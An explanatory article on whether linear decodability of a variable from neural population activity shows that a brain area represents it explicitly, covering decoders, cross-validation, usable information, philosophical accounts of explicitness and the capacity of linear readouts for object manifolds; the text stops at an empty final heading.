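# Linear decodability as a criterion for explicit representation in neuroscience

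## Neural populations and linear decoders

A variable, such as which object an animal is looking at, is linearly decodable from a brain area if an experimenter can use a weighted sum of the activity of that area's neurons to predict it in data that weren't used to choose the weights. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the area represents the variable explicitly, meaning roughly that other neurons could extract it in one simple step. This practice raises the more general question of whether the brain represents everything an experimenter can read from its activity.

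Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. On each trial, a mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a time-out. Using activity from the 200 milliseconds after this feedback began, the researchers could decode whether the mouse had been right or wrong from nearly every region they recorded. They could also decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of 201 regions. Mice lick when water arrives, and the researchers suspect that much of the feedback signal comes from the licking. Being able to decode success from a region therefore may not show that the region is devoted to representing it.

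Results of this kind are getting easier to produce. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once and decoded the movements of licking mice from activity in more than 20 brain regions.

### From spikes to points in a space

Neurons send signals over long distances as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down the cell's output fibre. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces in a time window divided by the window's length, so six spikes in 100 milliseconds make 60 spikes per second. According to DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, most researchers studying the part of the brain that handles object recognition count spikes over tens or hundreds of milliseconds after a picture appears. Counting discards the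 exact timing of the spikes, which might matter. The evidence they review suggests that little is lost for object identity, since dividing the window into pieces shorter than 50 milliseconds yields no significant gain over a single 200-millisecond count. They concede that nobody can rule out every timing code, because someone can always propose a more complicated one.

The population response is the activity of many neurons at one moment, written as a vector r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_N) with one number per neuron. This vector is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The space is a plane for two neurons and three-dimensional for three. Distances and flat boundaries work the same way in the space for three hundred neurons, although nobody can picture it.

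Neurons are noisy, so showing the same picture twice gives two slightly different points, and showing it many times gives a cloud. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* treats each object as such a cloud. If the object moves, turns or grows, the cloud shifts elsewhere in the space. Decoding then becomes a geometric question of whether the clouds for different conditions lie apart and what sort of boundary is needed to separate them.

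Much of the work on this question concerns the ventral visual stream, the series of areas that primates rely on to recognise objects. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each cortical area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity that differs from picture to picture has spread through much of IT by about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. V1 neurons respond to simple local properties, such as the orientation of a bar. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, and few are detectors for one particular thing. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, with no obvious common feature among them. A single cell of that kind gives little information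 about which object is present, which is a good reason to study many cells together.

The order V1, V2, V4, IT is a simplification. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) note in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that about a third of the possible pairwise connections between visual areas exist, so signals also skip stages and flow backwards.

Researchers can seldom put electrodes into healthy human brains, so much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds, rather than spikes. It reports one number for each voxel, a block of tissue usually a few millimetres across. Each number pools the activity of a great many neurons. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical voxel in V1 measuring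 3 by 3 millimetres contains about 40,000 neurons. Other estimates are much higher. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* puts 16,000 to 24,000 neurons in a voxel of only 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres. At that density, a 3-millimetre cube would contain more than 400,000.

Pooling is only part of the difference. Experiments that combined electrodes with fMRI in monkeys found that the blood signal reflects an area's input and internal processing more than the spikes it sends out. According to *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012), the decisive evidence came from cases in which spiking was entirely absent but the blood response was just as strong. Excitation and inhibition can also look alike in the blood signal.

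Researchers still apply the same geometry to fMRI. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the usual procedure, multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). The experimenter picks a region of N voxels, treats each voxel as an axis, and looks for a boundary between the points from different conditions. But other brain areas receive spikes from the region, not a pattern across its voxels.

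### The linear decoder

For a question with two possible answers, say cat or dog, a linear decoder computes

ŷ = sign(w·r + b)

where r is the population response and w is a list of weights, one per neuron. The expression w·r is shorthand for the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N. The number b sets the threshold. If the weighted sum comes out above −b, the output is +1, which the experimenter reads as "cat"; if it comes out below, the output is −1, "dog". To predict a quantity such as wheel speed, the experimenter leaves out the sign function and takes w·r + b itself as the estimate.

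Suppose an experimenter records two neurons on six trials and finds these (invented) firing rates, in spikes per second:

| Animal shown | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | r₁ − r₂ − 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 3 | +2 | Cat |
| Cat | 21 | 11 | +3 | Cat |
| Cat | 28 | 17 | +4 | Cat |
| Dog | 7 | 3 | −3 | Dog |
| Dog | 16 | 11 | −2 | Dog |
| Dog | 22 | 17 | −2 | Dog |

Neuron 1 fires somewhat more for cats, but its rate also varies between trials, and no cut-off on that rate classifies more than four of the six trials correctly. Neuron 2 alone can't distinguish cats from dogs, because it takes the same three values for both. The decoder with w = (1, −1) and b = −7 classifies every trial correctly because the two neurons' rates rise and fall together. Subtracting neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's removes this shared variation and leaves the difference between cat and dog.

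On graph paper, this decoder's boundary is the straight line r₁ − r₂ = 7, with the cat trials on one side and the dog trials on the other. For three neurons the boundary is a plane, and for more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. The example also shows why a large weight need not mean that a neuron or voxel carries information about the variable on its own. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with two voxels, one informative and one containing only noise that the two share. A linear decoder gives the noise voxel a substantial negative weight.

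The formula also roughly describes a neuron. A neuron receives spikes from many others through synapses of different strengths, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fires when the total passes a threshold. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, which used linear decoders to tell words from pseudowords in the activity of monkey IT, compares the decoder's weights to synaptic strengths and its decision boundary to the spiking threshold. DiCarlo and colleagues likewise picture the decoder as a higher-stage neuron that receives input from the population.

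Much of the appeal of linear decoders over more powerful ones is that they resemble a neuron. If a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to recover a variable, one downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs might recover it too. The resemblance is only approximate, since real neurons also combine their inputs nonlinearly.

### Training, testing and chance

An experimenter finds the weights by fitting them to a set of trials with known answers, the training data. A good score on those trials means little, because with 100 neurons and 60 trials, some set of weights will nearly always label all 60 correctly, even if the labels have been shuffled at random. Fitting the weights to the accidents of a particular set of trials is called overfitting. To check for it, the experimenter tests the decoder on other trials, the test data.

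Recordings are expensive and trials are scarce, so setting a large share aside only for testing is wasteful. Cross-validation avoids this by testing on each part of the data in turn and fitting on the rest. In the word-reading study just mentioned, the researchers fitted the weights on 90% of the stimuli, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times so that every stimulus was tested once. The decoder's score is the average over the ten rounds.

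That score should be compared with what blind guessing would score. Guessing gets 50% when two conditions are equally common, but a decoder can score higher without using any neural activity when one condition is more common. The mice in the brain-wide study chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so a decoder that always output "correct" would score about 81%. Meshulam and colleagues instead reported balanced accuracy, which averages the decoder's accuracy on correct trials with its accuracy on wrong trials, so that blind guessing scores 50%.

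Even then, a decoder can beat chance because two slowly changing series happen to line up. Recordings drift slowly, for instance when a probe shifts in the tissue, and in the mouse task the patch appeared more often on one side for 20 to 100 trials at a stretch. Meshulam and colleagues therefore generated fake trial sequences, typically 200 of them, from the same random process that had produced the real ones, and tried to decode them from the real neural activity. The mouse had never seen the fake trials, so any success in decoding them had to be spurious, and the team corrected the real scores accordingly. For wheel movements, they instead used traces from other sessions, including those of other mice. Speeds from these sessions were easier to decode than velocities, which the team attributed to speed following a more stereotyped course during a turn.

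What a decoder's success shows also depends on the test data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder trained on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on fresh responses to the same two photographs. It should work in IT, but also in V1 and the retina, because two different photographs produce different responses at every stage. The decoder can therefore succeed without any information about cats or dogs in general. Adding more photographs does not solve the problem if the same ones appear in both training and testing. To support a claim about cats and dogs, the experimenter has to test the decoder on animals not used in training.

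### Present, usable, used

A decoder predicts the stimulus or the behaviour from brain activity, whereas an encoding model predicts the response of each neuron or voxel from features of the stimulus or the task. In the mouse study, for example, an encoding model predicted each neuron's firing from the movement of the wheel and the timing of the stimulus and feedback.

In both cases, the person making the prediction is outside the brain. de-Wit and colleagues call this the "experimenter-as-receiver" view and contrast it with "cortex-as-receiver", which concerns what the rest of the brain can do with the same activity. They illustrate the difference with a thermostat wired to a heater. One heater might run while current flows through the wire, whereas another might switch between on and off each time a current arrives. An engineer who measured only the wire could see the same current with either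 heater and would not know how the heater responded to it.

Saying that a brain area represents something, such as wheel speed in a mouse, can mean at least three things. The information may be present, meaning that activity in the area varies with wheel speed, so someone could predict the speed from recordings. It may be usable, meaning that the activity has a format from which a downstream reader (a neuron or area that receives it) could extract the speed. Or it may be used, meaning that a downstream reader does extract the speed, and what the mouse does next depends on it.

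## What it means for information to be explicit

The idea that information is explicit when it is easy to extract predates the use of linear decoders to test it, and one of its best-known examples does not involve neurons.

### Numerals and the work of reading them

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does it. He used numerals as an example. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. The Arabic numeral makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten (three tens and seven ones), and the binary numeral how it breaks down into powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). This makes it easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten, but harder to see that 4096 is a power of two. Powers of two are easier to recognize in binary,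 where each is a 1 followed by zeros and powers of ten have no such pattern. Multiplication is fairly easy in both systems but hard in Roman numerals.

All three notations carry the same information, since each numeral stands for exactly one number. They differ in how much work it takes to answer a particular question. Marr argued that a notation makes some information explicit while making other information harder to recover.

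Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, defined explicitness more by how quickly a system can retrieve and use information than by how the information is laid out. Written words encourage people to think about layout. A word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning on another page, and is immediately clear to a fluent reader. According to Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all these properties and proposed conditions on processing instead. For instance, the system must be able to tell the symbols apart easily and read them in constant time, meaning the time doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

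His example compares the numeral "5" with the expression "the fifth root of 3125". Both refer to five, but most people have to calculate to know what the expression refers to. Someone who had memorised the powers of five could skip the calculation, so the expression is more explicit for that person than for others, even though the written text is the same.

If information is explicit only when it can be read in constant time, hardly any sentence would count as explicit, because long sentences take longer to read than short ones. This condition suits populations of neurons better. A neuron sums its inputs in parallel, so a weighted sum over ten thousand neurons takes about as long as one over a hundred.

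Andy Clark built on Kirsh in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), which argues that a code can't be separated from the process that reads it. For Clark, information is more explicit the easier it is to use and the more ways a system can use it. Steiner objects that this describes what a system can do and ignores whether anything in it carries the information at the time. Someone thinking about lunch can easily recall the capital of France, but until she does, the fact is only stored in the strengths of her synapses. Steiner adds that a specialised part of the brain might hold information that no other part can reach, and this would fail Clark's test of varied use.

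These objections only slightly weaken the linear criterion. Experimenters apply it to activity at a particular moment, not to stored synaptic strengths. And information is usable if even one downstream reader has access to it, even if the rest of the brain does not.

### Other meanings of "explicit" and "implicit"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same words for a different distinction, which *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains and defends. For Dennett, a representation is explicit if it is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it, and implicit if it follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

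Dennett also recognised tacit representation, using a pocket calculator as his example. It answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up a rule of arithmetic. Engineers used the rules to design circuits that give the right answers, but did not store the rules in the calculator's memory.

Object recognition involves something like both implicit and tacit representation. Which object an animal is looking at more or less follows from the pattern of light on its retina, together with facts about what objects look like from different angles. Object identity is therefore implicit in the retina, roughly in Dennett's sense. The connections along the visual pathway can embody those facts tacitly, as a calculator's circuits embody arithmetic, without any part of the brain storing them as statements.

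Psychologists often use "explicit" in another sense, because they study what a person can report or judge. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1999) treat explicitness as depending on how much of a piece of knowledge a person represents. When knowledge is most implicit, a mental state reflects a property, such as being a cat, without attributing it to any particular thing. Knowledge is most clearly explicit when a person represents that she herself knows the fact. In a reply, Hampton questioned whether implicit knowledge uses the same concepts as explicit knowledge with parts missing, and suggested that it might take a different form.

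Psychologists apply the word "explicit" to what a whole person knows, while neuroscientists apply it to activity at one place in the brain, so information can be explicit in one sense but not the other. Some people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing, yet guess correctly whether a light is present far more often than chance would allow, a condition called blindsight. Their knowledge of the light is implicit for Dienes and Perner, but a linear decoder might easily detect the light from activity in some surviving brain area. Steiner makes a similar point about ordinary vision, since most of what the visual system processes never becomes conscious. Conversely, a person who looks at a cat and says "cat" has explicit knowledge of what it is, but that information is not explicit in her retina.

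### Why information alone is not enough

Neuroscientists need some notion of format because the ordinary mathematical measure of information gives an awkward answer about vision. That measure starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable s:

H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If an animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between s and a population response r is the amount by which knowing r reduces this uncertainty on average:

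I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Here H(s | r) is the uncertainty about s that remains once r is known. Mutual information is zero when the response and the variable are independent, and it equals H(s) when the response fully determines the variable.

Now suppose that s affects a first response r₁, that r₁ affects a second response r₂, and that r₂ has no other route to s. The data processing inequality states that

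I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁)

Processing can preserve or lose information, but can't create it. All the visual information an animal has about the object in front of it passes through its retinas, so V1 and IT can't have more of it than the retinas do. If the object is a dog, its bark could add information, because sound reaches the brain by another route. Past experience of dogs helps the brain interpret the image, but it isn't new evidence about what the object is.

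The retina carries at least as much information about object identity as inferior temporal cortex (IT) does. If representing an object only meant carrying information about it, the stages in between would seem to achieve nothing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual answer, which is that the later stages put the information into a more usable format, a process DiCarlo and colleagues call untangling. Usable information can then increase from stage to stage while total information stays the same or falls.

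### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a formula. Choose a class V of allowed decoders, each of which takes r and assigns a probability to every possible value of s. Penalise a decoder by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so that confident mistakes cost a lot. Then

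H_V(s | r) = the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can achieve

I_V(r → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | r)

where H_V(s) is the lowest average penalty for decoders in V that have to ignore r. If V contains every possible decoder, I_V is simply the mutual information. If V is smaller, I_V can be smaller too, and the data processing inequality no longer applies to it.

An invented example shows how. Half the animals in an experiment are cats, a quarter are small dogs and a quarter are large dogs. One neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for cats, 5 for small dogs and 15 for large dogs. A second neuron, one stage later, fires at a rate equal to the difference between the first neuron's rate and 10. It therefore fires at 0 for cats and 5 for dogs of either size. The information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog is then:

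| Allowed decoders | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the rate | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One cut-off on the rate | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression on the rate | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The top row shows mutual information, which doesn't change because the first neuron's firing rate already determines whether an animal is a cat or a dog. A decoder with one cut-off, such as 12 spikes per second, identifies the large dogs but can't separate the small dogs from the cats, so it classifies three-quarters of the animals correctly. Logistic regression, a common linear decoder, turns a weighted sum smoothly into a probability. With one neuron, this probability can only rise steadily with the firing rate, fall steadily or stay flat. Dogs are equally common at rates above and below those for cats, so the best fit gives the same probability at every rate.

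Both of these decoders are linear, but the first neuron has usable information under only one of them. An experimenter who calls information "linearly decodable" therefore also has to state the exact class of decoders and how they are scored.

The second neuron makes it easier to tell cats from dogs, but it does not distinguish small dogs from large ones. The choice between Marr's numerals involves a similar trade-off, except that the numerals only make some questions harder to answer, while a reader of the second neuron alone cannot recover the dog's size.

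The formula also helps to explain why researchers disagree about simple decoders. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe two views in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Researchers who want to know how much information a response contains should prefer powerful decoders, provided there are enough data to fit them. A decoder that is too simple misses some of the information, so its score is only a lower bound on the total. Other researchers deliberately limit the decoder because they use it to model how the rest of the brain reads the response. A low score can therefore be a good estimate of the information a particular kind of reader can use, even when it is a poor estimate of the information present.

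### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort how scientists talk about representation into three levels, which correspond closely to the claims that information is present, usable or used. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research questions.

At the broadest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement. This is enough for much of computer science, where people call the activity in any layer of a network a representation of its input and study the mathematical properties of that activity. But it makes it unclear what a given state represents. A V1 neuron that responds to an edge also carries information about the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface, so it represents all three.

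If representing something only means carrying information about it, a representation also cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but it carries as much information about the location as anyone else's, because flipping an image loses no information.

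At the level of usability, a representation has to contain information that could serve the system's goals, be in a format the system could exploit, or both. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode but useless. Object identity in the retina is very useful information, but it is in a format that is hard to exploit. Linear decoding is one of the standard methods at this level. It can support an account of how a brain might perform a task, and it can count against a specific hypothesis, such as that one area contains face identity in a linearly readable form.

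Linear decodability can't establish which tasks matter to the animal or which decoder is appropriate, because the experimenter has to assume both before starting. It also can't show that anything in the brain reads the information. The decoder's dictum, the inference that a region represents whatever can be decoded from it, overlooks this second limitation.

Claims about use are causal, so they require evidence that the state affects later processing or behaviour, ideally from interfering with it directly. Such evidence can show how a system works, but it often does not settle the format or the content. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's midbrain responds to small dark moving spots and is involved in catching prey, but they still disagree about whether its activity means "food" or "small moving object". Requiring actual use also excludes information that only becomes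 useful later. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound and will understand it only after learning the language.

At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark with stickers the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some people thought about use but published on usability, or thought about usability but published on information. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they thought at. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers knowingly publish weaker claims than the ones they have in mind.

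### Four measurable relations

Pohl and colleagues describe four relations that researchers look for when they claim that a response r represents a feature s. They illustrate these relations with a person deciding whether to eat an apple, where s is the apple's ripeness and n stands for other features, such as its colour.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes, I(s; r) / H(s).
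- **Specificity** is the share of the variation in the response that ripeness accounts for, I(s; r) / H(r).
- **Invariance** is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It equals 1 if, among apples of the same ripeness, colour makes no difference to the response.
- **Functionality** means that later processes, and in the end the decision to eat the apple, get their information about ripeness from this response.

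Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all run from 0 to 1. Typically, decoders estimate sensitivity and encoding models estimate specificity. Functionality has no comparable formula because it is causal. Activity that merely spills over into a neighbouring area could be just as informative about ripeness without affecting the decision.

The results also depend on which other features the experimenter considers. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues suggest using a variety that can be green when ripe. The experimenter can then check whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

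In the example with cats and dogs, both neurons have a sensitivity of 1. Specificity is two-thirds for the first neuron and 1 for the second, because the second neuron's rate does not vary with the size of the dog. Once the species is known, size explains all the remaining variation in the first neuron's rate, so its invariance to size is 0. The second neuron's rate has no remaining variation. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar trend along the visual pathway. Sophisticated decoders can recover an object's category from early visual areas, but responses in IT are more specific to category and more invariant to details such as the object's orientation.

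But none of these three measures captures format, because they use mutual information, which doesn't depend on how hard a response is to read. A code that assigned a different fixed pattern of activity to every object would score 1 for sensitivity and specificity, even if the patterns were scrambled. Pohl and colleagues treat the way the brain reads a response mainly as a matter of functionality. They are sceptical of requiring in advance that a representation be linear. A linear code is convenient, and evolution may have favoured it for important features, but a brain with many layers of neurons can read more complicated codes. They think experiments have to establish how complicated the brain's codes are.

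### Explicit to which reader?

Whether a response makes a variable explicit, and to what degree, depends on what will read it, so the definition is incomplete until it specifies the reader. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

Encryption is a good comparison because it sharply separates the information in a file from a reader's ability to use it. Suppose a long text is encrypted with an ordinary short key. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key until one produced sensible prose, so the encrypted file contains nearly all the information in the original. An eavesdropper with a normal computer gets practically nothing from it, while someone with the key can read the whole text in a moment. The file is identical in all three cases, so we can only say how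 explicit the text is relative to a particular reader.

Whether object identity is explicit in the retina also depends on the reader. If the reader is the rest of the visual system, object identity is readily available in the retina, because that system recovers it. But then everything a person can recognise by sight would be explicit in her retina, and the word would no longer distinguish one stage of vision from another. If the reader is a single neuron that can only take a weighted sum, object identity is much less explicit in the retina than in IT. Baker and colleagues note that this linear test can be too strict, because real neurons can do things a weighted sum can't. They note that it can also be too lenient when the decoder uses every recorded neuron, because a real neuron receives input from only a small fraction of the cells around it.

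Baker and colleagues use "user" to mean whatever receives a representation and carries out the task in question. The user could be the next brain area, the whole animal or a scientist with electrodes, so it doesn't have to be a little person in the head. A claim that inferior temporal (IT) cortex makes object identity explicit is complete once it specifies a user and what that user can do. With a linear decoder, the user receives the activity of all the recorded neurons, takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold.

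A linear decoder's success on test data shows that some set of linear weights can read out the information. A downstream neuron could use that information only if its synapses had suitable strengths, whether through learning or development, and the decoder's score gives no direct evidence that any neuron's synapses do.

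## The mathematics of linear separability

For some arrangements of population responses, no flat boundary separates two groups of stimuli, however much information the responses carry. But a boundary can also exist for almost any grouping simply because the experimenter recorded many neurons and showed few stimuli.

### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture C. Juice follows only A in the first half of a session and only C in the second half. Neuron 1 fires at 10 spikes per second throughout the second half and is silent in the first. Neuron 2 fires at 10 spikes per second when the monkey expects juice and is otherwise silent.

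| Picture | Half | Juice | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| C | First | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| A | Second | No | 10 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| C | Second | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |

Which half it is and whether juice is coming determine the picture, so neurons 1 and 2 together carry all the information about it. But picture A is on the screen when exactly one of the two neurons fires. This rule is called exclusive-or, and no linear decoder can compute it from those two neurons. On a graph of the two neurons' firing, the four points form a square, with the A trials at two opposite corners and the C trials at the other two. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (5, 5). If a line separated the A trials from the C trials, each pair's midpoint would be on the same side as the pair, so (5, 5) would have to be on both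 sides at once.

Neuron 3 fires only when both of the others do. This moves one corner of the square out of the plane, and a decoder with weights 1, 1 and −2 then classifies all four trials correctly. Neuron 3 changes the format of the information without adding any, since its rate follows from the other two.

A third neuron that took a weighted sum of the first two would not have helped, because the four points would still form a flat parallelogram whose diagonals cross at their midpoints. More generally, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that weighted sums plus constants leave linear separability unchanged if they keep different responses different. If they merge some responses, they can reduce it but never increase it. Any gain in linear separability from one stage of processing to the next must therefore come from a nonlinear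 step, such as a firing threshold.

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one variable. Neuron 3 responds to both the half of the session and the juice. Its mixed selectivity is nonlinear because its firing rate is not the sum of one contribution from the half and another from the juice.

### How many points a boundary can split

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a boundary exists when there are more points. Take P points in the space of N neurons. Each point can have the label +1 or −1, so there are 2^P possible labellings. Assume for now that the boundary passes through the origin (b = 0) and that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is then

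C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ]

where "P−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of P − 1. Dividing by 2^P gives the fraction of labellings that work. This fraction equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes it easy to see how it behaves. With 1,000 neurons and 1,900 points, a boundary exists for about 99% of labellings. With 2,000 points it exists for exactly half of them, and with 2,100 for about 1.5%.

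The change from almost always to almost never is sharp when N is large, and it happens at P = 2N. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, describes this limit of two points per input as the capacity of a perceptron, another name for a linear decoder of this kind.

A decoder with an adjustable threshold does slightly better. The threshold works like an extra neuron that always fires at the same rate, so N + 1 replaces N in the formula. With four points and two neurons, the decoder can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it cannot separate are the exclusive-or and the same labelling with A and C swapped.

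### From points to object manifolds

A dog's object manifold is the set of neural responses it evokes across all its positions, sizes, poses and lighting. To recognise the dog despite these changes, a linear decoder must place the whole manifold on one side of its boundary.

The hardest case is a manifold that extends without bound in D directions. Moving along any of these directions changes the decoder's weighted sum at a steady rate, unless the weights are at right angles to it. On an unbounded manifold, even a slow change would eventually carry the sum across the threshold. The weights must therefore be at right angles to all D directions of every object, which makes PD conditions for P objects and leaves N − PD dimensions in which the weights can still vary. Within those remaining dimensions each object shrinks to a single point, so Cover's result applies:

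P = 2(N − PD)

P(1 + 2D) = 2N

P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

With 1,000 neurons and D = 10, the limit is about 95 objects, compared with 2,000 single points. Ninety-five objects use up 950 dimensions and leave 50, enough for about 100 points. A ninety-sixth object would leave only 40 dimensions, enough for 80 points, fewer than the 96 needed.

Real manifolds are bounded, because firing rates are. Their capacity must lie somewhere between the two extremes, but a range of 95 to 2,000 is too wide to be of much use. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, calculated exact values for some simple shapes placed at random. The simplest is a line segment, which is roughly what an object traces out when only its contrast changes. For segments the capacity follows from

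N/P = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R

where R is half the segment's length divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. With 1,000 neurons, a decoder can separate about 2,000 segments of negligible length, 1,000 segments with R = 1, or 667 unbounded lines. At R = 1 the two ends of a segment are statistically unrelated, so 1,000 segments are exactly as hard to separate as 2,000 random points. For D-dimensional balls with R = 1, the capacity is 2/(D + 1) per neuron, or about 182 ten-dimensional balls for 1,000 neurons.

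### Radius, dimension and the placing of centres

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended the theory from segments and balls to manifolds of any shape, including those of real objects, by working out which part of a manifold constrains the boundary. The weights of the boundary with the widest margin are a combination of one point, called the anchor point, from each manifold's convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains it). A manifold's anchor point depends on the orientations of the other manifolds, so its positions over many random arrangements show which parts of the manifold matter for classification.

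The manifold's radius R is the typical distance of the anchor points from its centre, relative to the distance of the centre from the origin. Its dimension D measures how widely the anchor points spread over different directions. A manifold has nearly the same capacity as a ball with this radius and dimension, provided the dimension is above about five. If the radius is not too small, the capacity is roughly

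P/N ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

1,000 neurons can separate about 20 objects of radius R = 1 and dimension D = 100. Either halving the radius or cutting the dimension to 40 raises this number to about 50. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) stresses this trade-off. Two brain areas can make objects equally separable with different geometries, so neither capacity nor a decoding score shows how an area separates them.

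A manifold's effective dimension, the one that matters for linear separability, can be much smaller than the number of directions in which the manifold extends. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small compared with its distance from the origin, its effective dimension is about 14. As it grows, the short axes also start to constrain the boundary, and the effective dimension rises towards 200.

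These calculations assume that the manifolds lie in random directions from the origin. If their centres are correlated, the gaps between them are smaller than their distance from the origin suggests, and manifolds of the same radius and dimension are harder to separate. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, therefore measure the alignment of the centres separately. They also define capacity in a way that suits recorded data. They project the activity onto fewer and fewer random directions to find how few a flat boundary needs to separate the manifolds under random labels. Capacity is higher when fewer directions are needed.

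Capacity is an average over random labellings, most of which put about half the objects in each class. An animal more often has to pick out one object from many. For single points, capacity rises steeply as the smaller class shrinks. According to Chung and colleagues, capacity for manifolds also rises only if their radius R is small enough that fR² is well below 1, where f is the fraction of objects in the smaller class.

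A high capacity also means only that suitable weights exist. Chung and colleagues (2015) assume that the decoder has access to every point on every manifold. They leave open how well it would do after seeing a limited sample, which is all an experimenter or an animal ever has.

### When success comes too cheaply

A linear decoder with a threshold can separate every possible labelling of up to N + 1 points in general position. Requiring an output of exactly +1 or −1 for each of N + 1 points gives N + 1 equations. The decoder's N weights and one threshold provide N + 1 unknowns, so a solution always exists for points in general position. Learning theorists call N + 1 the decoder's VC dimension. Chung explains that the VC dimension is the largest number of points for which all labellings can be separated, whereas capacity is the number for which half of them can.

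Many experiments use fewer than N + 1 stimuli. The average responses to eight stimuli are eight points, and seven neurons are enough to split them in any way. Cross-validation on fresh trials of the same eight stimuli doesn't remove this problem, because a population that gave each stimulus a random pattern would also pass. The experimenter could therefore claim that the area represents any grouping of the eight stimuli, even a random one.

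One remedy is to test the decoder on images that were not used to fit it, as with the photographs of cats and dogs. Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 neurons while showing 20 objects in 10 views each. These 200 points are few enough for a linear decoder to fit any labels, so finding weights that separate ten of the objects from the other ten shows nothing about the manifolds. If the experimenter fits the weights to seven views of each object and tests them on the other three, the decoder can succeed only if an object's unseen views tend to fall on the same side as its other views. The test is harder and more informative if the unseen views differ greatly from those used for fitting, for example if the objects are larger than in any of them.

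### Generalising to new conditions

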